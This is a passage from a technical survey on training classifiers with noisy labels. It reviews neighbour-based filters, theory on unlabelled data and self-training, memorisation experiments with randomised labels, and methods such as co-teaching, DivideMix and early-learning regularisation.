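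*Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* (Iscen, Valmadre and colleagues, 2022) uses the neighbours' average without flagging any labels as suspect. It adds a loss that grows as a network's prediction for an example moves away from the weighted average of its predictions for the nearest neighbours, which it finds using the network's own features. The table shows accuracy on photos with 40% wrong labels. All three versions also used mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of photos.

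| Training method | Random wrong labels | Wrong results from image searches |
|---|---|---|
| All photos, ordinary loss | 51.6% | 57.2% |
| All photos, neighbour consistency added | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Only the correctly labelled photos | 61.5% | 59.7% |

Perfect removal did best with random errors, but neighbour consistency did slightly better with search errors, perhaps because an image that a search wrongly returns for a class often resembles that class and still contains useful information. When 80% of the labels were random errors, the extra loss lowered accuracy from 21.0% to 14.2%.

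### When unlabelled examples help

When a filter hides a label, the example remains as unlabelled data, so results about unlabelled data are also relevant to filters. Unlabelled examples show where the data are dense, which helps only if density is related to the labels. Mey and Loog describe a causal argument about when it is. If the inputs cause the label, as risk factors cause a disease, then under a common assumption about causes, the distribution of the inputs contains no information about the rule that connects them to the label. The distribution can contain such information if the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

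In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál studied simple rules that classify points on a line. They proved that if the inputs have a smooth distribution, knowing it completely reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They also showed that common semi-supervised methods can predict badly even on nearly ideal data, where each class forms a single-peaked cluster containing no examples from other classes.

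The cluster assumption allows much larger gains. Rigollet's *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* analyses a method that finds clusters from unlabelled data and gives each one the majority label of its labelled members. As Mey and Loog present the result, the error bound depends on the strength of each cluster's majority. If all the data form one known cluster in which a share p of labels is positive, the expected excess error with n labels is at most 2δ exp(−nδ²/2), where δ = |2p − 1|. In a pure cluster δ is 1, and 20 labels bring the bound below 0.01%. With a 55/45 split δ is 0.1, so it takes about 100 times as many labels to reach the same exponent.

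The advantage shrinks as labels become plentiful. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, proved that for any fixed gap between clusters, unlabelled data become unnecessary once there are enough labelled examples. Unlabelled data help when the gap is too narrow to detect from the labelled examples but wide enough to detect from the unlabelled ones. Neighbour filters probably also help less when labels are plentiful, since an ordinary model can then find the boundary without them.

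### When correct neighbours can repair wrong labels

In self-training, one model predicts labels for unlabelled examples and a second model trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the second model corrects the wrong pseudo-labels instead of copying them.

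Two examples count as neighbours if small changes, such as those used to create extra training images, can make them identical. The main condition, called expansion, is that any small set of examples within a class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the set. Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of a class and c is 6. The neighbourhood of the mistakes then covers at least 60% of the class, so at least 50% of the class consists of correctly labelled neighbours. A model that gives neighbours the same prediction can't match the pseudo-labels of both groups, and it contradicts fewer pseudo-labels if it rejects the wrong 10%.

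The theorem requires fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class to be wrong, and c to be above 3 for sets up to that size. The value of c in the formula can't exceed 1 divided by the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. Let μ bound the share of examples that a small change could carry into another class. If the second model best balances fitting the pseudo-labels against consistency between neighbours, its error is at most

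2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, the bound is 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%. The proof does not depend on where the pseudo-labels came from, so it also covers human labels whose errors are determined by the input.

Expansion is a property of the whole population of possible inputs. Training images are usually too far apart to be neighbours under this definition, so the correction depends on the network behaving consistently on the inputs between them. A filter that compares only the training images can't rely on this consistency, so it needs them to be densely packed.

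### When careful annotators split 55 to 45

Wei and colleagues assume that each example has one correct label. Suppose instead that careful annotators call each online comment in a dense region acceptable 55% of the time and offensive 45% of the time. Each comment has one annotator's answer, and none of the answers is a mistake. The label probabilities are perfectly smooth because they are the same for every comment, but two neighbouring comments have the same label only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time.

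A filter that flags a label when it differs from the majority of the nearest neighbours gives these results:

| Neighbours used | B labels flagged | A labels flagged | Share of A after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 65% | 35% | 70% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 87% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A larger neighbourhood makes the prediction more reliable, but it also makes the filter do more damage. With 1,001 neighbours, the filter flags nearly every B label, so almost 100% of the labels left in the cleaned data are A. A neural network that has learned the average for the region without memorising individual labels would have much the same effect.

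Removing the B labels does no harm if the user wants only the most likely answer, because A is the best single answer throughout the region. It may even help a weak classifier, as in Wilson's analysis. But it does harm when the user needs probabilities. A model that gives A a probability of 55% has an average cross-entropy of 0.69 on new annotators' answers. A model that learns from the cleaned data to give A 99% has an average of 2.08, and its users can't tell from its output that almost half of careful readers would disagree.

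### Dense boundaries and shared mistakes

Neighbour filters can also remove correct labels when every example has one clear answer, if the boundary between classes runs through a dense region. Suppose examples lie along a line, with class A to the left of the boundary packed three times as densely as class B to the right. The filter keeps a label only if it matches the majority within a distance h. Around a B example at distance x from the boundary, the amounts of B and A are in the ratio h + x to 3(h − x). A is in the majority whenever x is less than h/2, so the filter removes every B label in that strip and no A labels, though all the labels are correct. Each further pass has fewer B labels to count, so it removes more, and the strip widens towards two thirds of h.

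The worst case is a smooth error, where similar examples have the same wrong label. Suppose annotators label 700 of 1,000 dark photos of dogs "cat". A filter with a large enough neighbourhood flags the 300 correct labels, and removing them raises the noise rate in this group from 70% to 100%. The expansion condition does not help if the dark photos form a separate cluster and all have the wrong label, because the neighbourhood of the cluster is then just the cluster, even if the cluster contains only 5% of all dogs.

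Iscen and colleagues say that their method relies on the errors being too weak or too unstructured to overwhelm the correct labels. After training on the search errors, their network still predicted some of the wrong labels, which they attribute to visual patterns that the wrong and true classes share.

### Better features, soft labels and abstention

Defenders of neighbour methods can reply that many of these failures come from a poor measure of similarity. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty ran into this problem when they separated handwritten 1s from 2s by comparing pixels. Their basic method labelled most of the digits as 1, and they warned against fully trusting the similarity graph. Accuracy improved greatly when they adjusted the predictions to match the expected share of each class. Features that ignored brightness could also help with the dark photos, because each dog in a dark photo would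 then have well-lit dogs among its neighbours, and the wrong labels could become a minority.

However, features help only if the input contains the information that determines the label. If the difference between the A and B labels lies in the annotators, no description of the comments will separate them. Soft labels work better in this case. The neighbours' average in that region is already 55% A, and a model trained on that average would keep the split, whereas rounding it to 100% removes it. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to suspect images that seem to belong to one of the known classes, keeping them and training on a set of candidate labels for each. But if every comment were clearly acceptable and 45% of the labels were mistakes, the neighbours' average would be the same 55%, and a soft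 label would preserve the errors.

A filter can also abstain near boundaries and in mixed regions, flagging a label only when its neighbours agree strongly. Afonso and Berton suggest a threshold of 0.8 when in doubt. Requiring at least 12 of 15 neighbours to contradict a label would reduce the share of B labels flagged in the 55/45 region from 65% to 4%. However, this stricter rule has lower recall where the labels really are wrong. In a region where every example is truly A and 20% of the labels are random slips, it catches only 65% of the slips, while the majority rule catches 99.6%. Abstention does little against smooth errors, because the neighbours agree strongly on the wrong answer. If 90% of the dark dogs had the label "cat", the stricter rule would still flag about 94% of the correct labels.

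## Experiments with corrupted labels: what networks learn when nothing is removed

The guarantees for ordinary training do not cover a network that memorises its labels, so we need experiments to find out what such a network learns from noisy data.

### The design

Researchers start with a dataset whose labels they trust and give a known share of the training examples wrong labels. They train a network as if every label were correct, then test it on examples with clean labels. They can vary the noise while keeping the inputs and the network the same. Because they know which labels are wrong, they can also check during training whether the network predicts the true label or the wrong one for each corrupted example.

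The drawback is that the errors are artificial. A random number generator usually picks them without regard to the photo, so most of these experiments test symmetric or class-dependent noise, which networks tolerate more easily than many human errors.

"50% corrupted" can also mean different things. Some researchers draw the new label from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, a tenth of the redrawn labels are then correct by chance, so 45% of all labels are wrong.

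A bigger difference is whether the noise replaces clean labels or dilutes them. Replacement removes correct labels as the noise rate rises. Dilution keeps every clean example and adds randomly labelled ones. Suppose we have 10,000 clean photos in ten classes. We can redraw ten elevenths of the labels at random, or keep them all and add ten randomly labelled photos for each clean one:

| | Replacement | Dilution |
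|---|---|---|
| Total labels | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| Correct labels | 1,818 | 20,000 |
| Noise rate | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Equivalent number of clean labels | about 83 | about 909 |

The last row uses the squared rule from the theory of symmetric noise, with a relative signal strength of 1/11. At the same noise rate, the diluted dataset is worth 11 times as much, so results from one design do not apply to the other.

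### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters still learned all of them, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing would give. With the original labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.8% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels. The researchers used the same training settings for random and real labels, and fitting the random ones took only slightly longer.

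This challenged the usual explanation of why networks predict well. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if networks could represent only simple patterns, they could not have fit the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network can fit any labels for n examples if it has 2n + d weights, where d is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, that is a little over 100,000 weights, far fewer than their networks had.

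When Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily as the share of randomised labels grew.

### Regular patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied what networks learn before they fit the training data perfectly. They trained 100 networks from different starting points for one pass through the data. With real labels, nearly all the networks got certain examples right and certain others wrong. With random labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Real data therefore contain shared patterns that networks learn quickly, and some examples fit these patterns better than others.

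One experiment randomised 20% to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the noise. Over the same period, more and more images lay so close to a boundary between classes that a tiny change in their pixels would alter the prediction. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

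Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the two phases on MNIST by replacing labels, always with wrong ones. Their network reached 98.6% accuracy with clean labels.

| Noise rate | Wrongly labelled images for which the network predicts the true label, after 5 passes | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 passes |
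|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Test accuracy peaked after three to six passes on average. The network began memorising wrong labels after about ten to twelve passes, and by the end it reproduced at least 96% of them. Its final test accuracy was close to the share of correct labels, which is roughly what a classifier would score by copying the label of the most similar training image.

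Most of the damage in this experiment came from memorisation. At 60% noise, a network stopped at the best moment lost about 4 points of accuracy compared with training on clean labels, while one trained to the end lost about 55. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the loss without removing any examples, although finding the best moment here required clean test labels.

Baygorrea and Gomes also gave every training image a wrong label. The network scored 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Labels with 90% symmetric noise would contain no information about the true class, but at 100% they are informative again, because the images in each class receive every label except the correct one.

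### Why correct labels dominate at first

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same two phases occur even in a linear model, where they are simple enough to analyse. Each example x is a point in a high-dimensional space. Cats cluster around a point v and dogs around the opposite point, −v, and each example is randomly offset from its cluster's centre. The model computes a probability p of "cat" from a weighted sum of the values in x.

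Let y be 1 if the label is "cat" and 0 if it is "dog". Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the average of

(y − p)x

over all the examples. Each example therefore pushes the weights along the line through its own position, with a strength equal to the gap between its label and the model's prediction. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 40% of the labels are wrong. Leaving aside some details of the proof, training goes as follows:

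1. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every example, so every push has a strength of 0.5. A correctly labelled cat pushes the weights by 0.5 in the direction of v. So does a correctly labelled dog, because both its position and its y − p are negative. Wrongly labelled examples push the opposite way. The total is (600 − 400) × 0.5 = 100 in the direction of v, which is the direction that separates cats from dogs. The offsets point in unrelated directions, so their pushes do not add up in the same way.
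2. As the model learns, the gap shrinks for correct labels and grows for wrong ones. Once the model gives each example's true class 60%, a correct label pushes with a strength of 0.4 and a wrong one with 0.6. The totals are 600 × 0.4 = 240 and 400 × 0.6 = 240, so they cancel along v. At this point the model predicts the true class even for the wrongly labelled examples.
3. What remains are the pushes along the individual offsets. With enough dimensions, these are nearly at right angles to one another, so the model can change its prediction for one example with little effect on the rest. Each wrong label now pushes 1.5 times as hard as each correct one, and the model gradually memorises them.

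Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to large datasets with tight clusters and slightly fewer dimensions than examples. The model's accuracy in predicting the true labels of the wrongly labelled examples starts at about 50% and rises above 99.99%, but if training continues, the model eventually memorises every wrong label. They observed the same sequence in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, but this network learned the true labels of only some of the wrongly labelled photos before memorising the wrong ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the argument to a neural network, proving that at the end of a first stage of training, the network's outputs agree with the correct labels and contradict the wrong ones.

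This explains why predictions from early in training can reveal wrong labels, which many training methods exploit. It also suggests that these predictions will miss errors that share a pattern. The correct labels outweigh the wrong ones at first because the wrong ones are in the minority along v and have no other direction in common. If annotators had labelled most dark photos of dogs "cat", the pushes from those errors would add up along whatever direction represents darkness, and the model would learn the mistake early.

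### Diluting clean labels with random ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested much higher noise by diluting the clean data. They kept all the clean examples, added a fixed number of randomly labelled ones for each, and trained standard networks without filtering. The table shows the heaviest noise they tried on each dataset.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Noise rate | Frequency of the correct label compared with each wrong label | Test accuracy |
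|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 11 to 10 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 2 to 1 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | about 200 to 1 | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the five the network rates most probable. The MNIST result is the most striking, because the noise is just below the 90% threshold at which learning becomes impossible. On ImageNet the correct label is still much more common than any single wrong one, since the errors are spread over 999 classes.

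Accuracy depended on the network. The 91% came from a four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% with the same labels. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network lost accuracy more slowly than smaller ones.

To get enough noisy examples, Rolnick and colleagues reused the clean photos, so each appeared once with its correct label and many times with random ones. Reusing photos might have made the task easier, because a network can't memorise several different labels for the same photo. To check, they took 2,500 clean MNIST images and drew the noisy examples either from the same images or from new ones. The results were almost identical.

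A wrongly labelled photo does the most damage when it looks like the photos the network needs to classify. When the added photos came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, and had random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy fell only about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 photos. Adding images of pure static did no noticeable harm.

### When one wrong label is especially common

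Human errors are rarely spread evenly over the wrong classes, so Rolnick and colleagues also tried structured noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. If the noise is uniform, 3 in every 21 labels for a digit are correct and each wrong class gets 2. They then made one wrong class increasingly common, until it appeared as often as the correct one. In some runs this class was the digit that networks most often confuse with the true one, in others it was the digit they least often confuse with it, and in others it was chosen at random.

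Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one, and then it collapsed. The theory predicts this, since the correct label is then no longer the most common. Which wrong digit was most common made little difference, though digits chosen at random reduced accuracy slightly more than digits easily confused with the correct one.

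Priebe and colleagues changed labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to the next class in a fixed order, so all errors for a class went to one other class. The limit is then 50% instead of 90%, and their networks tolerated noise up to about that level. In both experiments the errors depended only on the true class, so neither shows what happens when the wrong label is the most common one for a particular kind of photo. Researchers disagree about what these results imply for human errors.

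### How much clean data dilution requires

Networks need more clean labels to tolerate a higher proportion of random ones. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when each came with 10 random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The number of clean labels required rose slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to clean labels. Once a training set was large enough, adding more data brought little improvement.

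The squared rule gives nearly the same answer. Adding α random labels per clean one turns n clean labels into n(1 + α) labels with a signal strength of 1/(1 + α), which are worth about n/(1 + α) clean ones. To keep that value constant, n must grow in proportion to 1 + α. Going from 10 to 50 random labels per clean label should then require 51/11, or about 4.6, times as many clean labels, and the experiment required about 5 times as many.

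By the same rule, the 2,000 clean labels mixed with 20,000 random ones are worth only about 180 clean labels. A perfect filter would recover all 2,000. That gain matters a great deal if data are scarce and very little if the network already has more than it needs. Rolnick and colleagues noted that clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy ones, but left open whether cleaning would reduce the amount of data required.

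### Noise as a smaller batch

Networks usually train on small batches of examples, averaging the weight changes computed from each example before applying them. Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128, so with 10 random labels per clean one, a batch contains only about 12 examples from the clean set. The changes from the random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from the clean labels point the same way. Rolnick and colleagues describe the noise as reducing the effective batch size.

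With an infinitely large batch, the random labels would contribute exactly their average. For m classes, the loss for an example would then be proportional to

−log p(true class) − (α/m) × (sum of log p over all m classes).

The second term is lowest when every class has the same probability, so it makes the network less confident but does not change which class is most probable. With ten classes and α = 10, the loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of 18% and each of the others 9%. At the start of training, when each class has a probability of 10%, the average gradient has the same direction as with clean labels but is 1/(1 + α) times as large.

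Two experiments support this account. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a network directly on this averaged loss, accuracy did not fall as α increased. With actual noisy labels, larger batches improved accuracy, up to the largest size they tried, 256. Lower learning rates, which make smaller changes at each step, also worked better as the noise increased. Anyone with noisy labels can try both adjustments before discarding data. However, averaging helps only if the errors cancel out, and errors that follow a pattern will not.

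### What later work has changed

Whether a network starts to fit correct or wrong labels first depends partly on how it is trained. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) used the entire dataset as one batch and found that networks started to fit the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones. It explains that when wrong labels are a small minority, each wrongly labelled example can get a larger share of the initial progress. Small batches weaken the effect because each contains different errors. On MNIST with 20% noise, the reversal lasted for one update. At that point the network matched 10.8% of the wrong labels, about the rate expected by chance, and 2.9% of the correct ones. One update later, it matched 5.7% of the wrong labels and 48.1% of the correct ones.

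More importantly, memorising wrong labels does not always ruin a network's other predictions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add and then memorised the errors, consistent with early learning. By the end of training, they reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly.

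Liu and Lu found that a network can retain a rule even when its answers no longer show it. They trained networks on addition modulo 113, which gives the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. The weights of each neuron formed a wave with one main frequency and several weaker ones. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the networks did badly on new sums, but keeping only the main frequencies restored nearly perfect accuracy. This worked because they knew what form the rule would take. A more general method, intended to separate the neurons that store the rule from those that store the errors, helped less.

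Sums follow an exact rule, so a network may be able to store exceptions without disturbing the rule. Images have no such rule, and memorising a wrong label for one image probably also changes the predictions for similar ones, which would explain the large losses on MNIST.

Training fewer of a model's parameters also reduces memorisation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work on language models trained with 20% to 60% label noise, in which training a small set of parameters was generally more robust than retraining the whole model. Zhu and colleagues' results with fixed DINOv2 features fit this pattern.

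## Experiments with methods that select or relabel during training

Stopping training early limits memorisation of wrong labels, but it also stops the network from learning hard examples with correct labels, which it tends to learn late. Since 2018, researchers have developed methods that train the network for longer and use its predictions as it trains to decide which labels to trust.

### Small-loss selection and co-teaching

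Small-loss selection trains a network only on the examples whose labels it currently predicts well, on the bet that these labels are right. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, applied it with two networks that train side by side. For each batch of 128 photos:

1. Each network computes its loss on every photo.
2. Each network selects a share R of the photos, those with the smallest losses.
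3. Each network updates its weights using only the photos that the other network selected.

The keep rate R starts at 100%, because the networks memorise little at first. Over the first ten passes through the data, R falls in equal steps to 100% minus the noise rate, so that the networks drop the suspect photos before memorising them. With 50% noise, R falls by five percentage points per pass and then stays at 50%. This schedule requires knowing the noise rate. Han and colleagues used the true rate and suggested estimating it from validation data when it is unknown.

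If a single network selected its own training photos, its mistakes would reinforce themselves. If it wrongly keeps a photo of a cat labelled "truck", training on that label lowers its loss on the photo, which makes it more likely to keep the photo next time. Two networks with different random starting weights make partly different mistakes. If only one of them has started to memorise the "truck" label, the other will not select the photo, so the first network gets no further training on it.

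The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten of 200 passes. MentorNet is an earlier selection method, used here in a single-classifier version. The loss correction estimates the noise rates between classes from a network trained on the noisy labels.

| Noise | Plain training | MentorNet | Co-teaching | Loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% | 84.6% |
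| 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 59.8% |
| 45%, all to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 6.6% |

Under symmetric noise, most of the gain came from selection, and co-teaching beat MentorNet by only two or three points, compared with 14 points when all the mislabelled examples of a class were given the same wrong label. The loss correction did best with light noise and failed badly when its estimate of the noise was poor. The networks in the plain training results had already memorised their labels, so early stopping would have recovered part of the gap.

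The best share to drop can be larger than the noise rate. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, Han and colleagues got these results:

| Share of each batch dropped | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 75.9% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |

Dropping 62.5% of the examples discards some correct labels, but it also removes wrong ones that a lower rate would leave in, and MNIST has more than enough easy examples. Dropping slightly more reduced performance by 19 points.

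A fixed keep rate also assumes that every batch has the same noise rate, which Sun and colleagues criticise as unrealistic. Even with purely random errors at a rate of 20%, the number of wrong labels in a batch of 128 typically ranges from about 17 to 34. Dropping 26 photos every time therefore discards correct labels from some batches and keeps wrong ones in others. Liu and colleagues also object that the network already classifies the photos with the smallest losses well, so it learns little from them, and that these photos may not be varied enough for it to do well on new ones.

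### Keeping the photo and dropping its label

Co-teaching makes no use of a dropped photo, even though a photo with a wrong label still shows what the data look like. In *A Semi-Supervised Two-Stage Approach to Learning from Noisy Labels*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) instead kept such photos as unlabelled data, a middle way between removing and relabelling them.

They first trained a network on all the noisy labels and deleted every label that differed from its prediction. Of the rest, they kept a label only if the network gave it a probability of at least 90%, or if it was among the most confident 10% of its class. They then continued training the same network with the ordinary loss on the kept labels and a second loss on every photo. The second loss requires no labels, since it penalises the network for giving different predictions for two randomly altered copies of the same photo.

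In their hardest test on CIFAR-10, they changed 60% of the labels in five of the ten classes, so 30% of all labels were wrong. Their filter left 16.8% of the photos with a correct label, 0.2% with a wrong one and 83% with none. The remaining labels were surprisingly clean, given that 60% of the photos originally labelled "cat" in this test were dogs. For comparison, they took an existing method that reweights the loss using estimated noise rates and converted its output into new labels, which increased the share of wrong labels from 30% to 45.9%.

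| Training method | No added noise | 20% symmetric | 60% in five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.9% | 82.4% | 56.2% |
| Plain, with balanced classes and a cleaner validation set | 87.8% | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| Full method | 88.0% | 84.5% | 75.8% |

Almost all of the improvement under heavy noise came from the changes in the second row. Balancing means sampling rare labels more often, so that each class counts equally. Suppose there are 100 photos of each class and 60 of the trucks are labelled "automobile", leaving 40 "truck" labels and 160 "automobile" labels. If each class has a total weight of 1, the correct labels on trucks have a weight of 40/40 = 1 and the wrong ones 60/160 = 0.375, so "truck" becomes the dominant label for trucks again. Balancing can't do this for cats and dogs, whose labels were swapped at equal rates. Dropping labels made more difference on MNIST, where plain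 training scored 52.9%, the improved baseline 76.7% and the full method 83.4%.

Deleting most of the labels did no harm when no noise had been added. The network had already learned from all of them in the first stage, so this does not mean the deleted labels were worthless.

### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, combined both ideas, using two networks as in co-teaching and treating suspect photos as unlabelled. Unlike co-teaching, DivideMix does not need to know the noise rate. It works as follows:

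1. Train both networks normally for a short warm-up period, 10 passes on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. Before each further pass, compute one network's loss on every photo. Correct labels tend to form a cluster of small losses and wrong labels a cluster of large ones, so fit two bell curves to the losses. The fit gives each photo a probability w of belonging to the small-loss cluster.
3. The other network treats photos with w of at least 0.5 as labelled and the rest as unlabelled.
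4. For a labelled photo, replace the label with a mixture, w × (given label) + (1 − w) × (network's prediction). For an unlabelled photo, use the average prediction of both networks on randomly altered copies.
5. Sharpen these soft labels by squaring each probability and rescaling, so that 60% cat and 40% dog becomes 69% and 31%.
6. Train on blends of pairs of photos and their soft labels, as in mixup.

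Under class-dependent noise, the networks became overconfident during the warm-up, and nearly all the losses shrank towards zero. This made the two clusters hard to separate. Penalizing confident predictions during the warm-up spread the losses out again.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with some labels redrawn at random from all ten classes, so a tenth of the redrawn labels are still correct. Each cell gives the accuracy after the best training pass, then the average over the last ten passes.

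| Labels redrawn | Labels wrong | Plain training | Mixup alone | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 86.8% / 82.7% | 95.6% / 92.3% | 96.1% / 95.7% |
| 50% | 45% | 79.4% / 57.9% | 87.1% / 77.6% | 94.6% / 94.4% |
| 80% | 72% | 62.9% / 26.1% | 71.6% / 46.7% | 93.2% / 92.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 42.7% / 16.8% | 52.2% / 43.9% | 76.0% / 75.4% |

With light noise, mixup at its best pass came within half a point of DivideMix without flagging any labels, but with 80% of the labels redrawn, it was more than 20 points behind. Selection alone did not close this gap. Co-teaching+, a successor to co-teaching that also discards unselected photos, reached 67.4% at its best pass, compared with 62.9% for plain training. The large gain came from combining selection with augmentation (training on altered copies of photos) and guessed labels for the suspect photos.

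Li, Socher and Hoi also removed parts of DivideMix one at a time:

| Version | CIFAR-10, 80% redrawn | CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | CIFAR-100, 80% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.2% | 93.4% | 60.2% |
| Two networks in training, one in testing | 93.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% |
| One network throughout | 92.6% | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| Given labels not mixed with predictions | 93.0% | 87.7% | 58.7% |
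| Without the extra augmentation | 92.2% | 89.5% | 58.2% |
| One network, with a standard semi-supervised method | 89.7% | 86.5% | 55.3% |

Having the networks filter for each other added 0.4 to 1.6 points (second and third rows). The simple version in the last row achieves most of the gain over mixup. Mixing given labels with predictions mattered most under class-dependent noise, where it added almost six points.

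Li, Socher and Hoi used a small validation set to choose how much the loss on suspect photos counted. They set this weight to zero for CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels redrawn or with class-dependent noise, and for two datasets with labels from the web. In those cases the suspect photos affected training only when they were blended with trusted ones.

### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues avoided sorting the examples at all. Their method, early-learning regularisation, keeps a running average t of the network's past predictions for each example and adds a term to the loss that draws the current prediction p towards it:

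λ × log(1 − Σ p_c t_c),

where the sum is over the classes and λ sets the strength of the term. The term falls as the prediction and the average agree more. Because the average starts to form before the network memorises wrong labels, it often favours the true class.

Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the true class a probability of 90%. In ordinary training, a wrong label pushes the network away from the true class with a strength of 0.9 (the gap between label and prediction), while a correct label pushes it towards that class with a strength of only 0.1. If the running average is also 90% and λ is 2, the extra term adds a push of 0.8 towards the true class. This reduces the wrong label's push to 0.1 and increases the correct label's to 0.9, so correct labels continue to dominate training after the point where wrong ones would normally take over.

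| Labels redrawn, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.0% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 53.8% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 91.2% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 73.9% |
| The same, with a different learning-rate schedule | 92.1% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 80.7% |

Under 40% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy from 42.7% to 73.3%. In the last row of the table, changing how the learning rate falls during training raised accuracy by almost seven points at the heaviest noise, so comparisons between papers that use different schedules can be misleading.

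Liu and colleagues then added mixup, a second network, and weight averaging, which computes the targets from a running average of the network's weights. With 80% of the labels redrawn, the basic method scored 72.5% in this experiment. Adding only the second network raised the score to 73.5%, only weight averaging to 76.5%, and only mixup to 81.4%. Adding all three raised it to 88.6%. With 40% redrawn, the three together added less than three points.

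Measured by its best pass, the full version scored 93.3% with 80% of labels redrawn, compared with 93.2% for DivideMix. It was also within half a point of DivideMix at 20% and 50%. Good accuracy under this kind of noise therefore doesn't seem to require deciding which individual labels are wrong, as long as something stops the network from memorising the wrong ones.

### Adding a label instead of replacing one

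Replacing a label early in training is risky because the network may still be wrong. In *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation*, Lienen and Hüllermeier (2023) proposed keeping the given label as a candidate and adding other plausible ones. Another class becomes a candidate if the network gives it a probability above a threshold that falls during training. The loss is zero once the candidates' total probability is at least 1 − α, for a small α.

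Suppose a photo has the label "truck", but the network gives "cat" a probability of 81% and "truck" 15%. With a threshold of 75%, "cat" becomes a candidate too. The two candidates total 96%, so if α is 5%, the loss is zero and the photo no longer pushes the network towards either label. Other, correctly labelled photos of cats can then determine which label the network predicts for this one.

With symmetric noise of 25%, 50% and 75% on CIFAR-10, plain training scored 79.1%, 55.0% and 30.0%, while data ambiguation scored 91.5%, 86.5% and 48.1%. Data ambiguation was unreliable at 75% noise, where its score is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. Early-learning regularisation scored 72.6% at that noise level. At 50% noise, data ambiguation's candidate sets for wrongly labelled photos increasingly included the true class, and some sets that had picked up a wrong class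 later lost it.

A method can also drop an example temporarily. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal* (Sedova, Zellinger and Roth, 2023) compares the weight change that each example would cause with the average change from another random batch. If the two point in opposite directions, the method skips the example for that update or, in some versions, gives it an alternative label. It checks the example again on the next pass.

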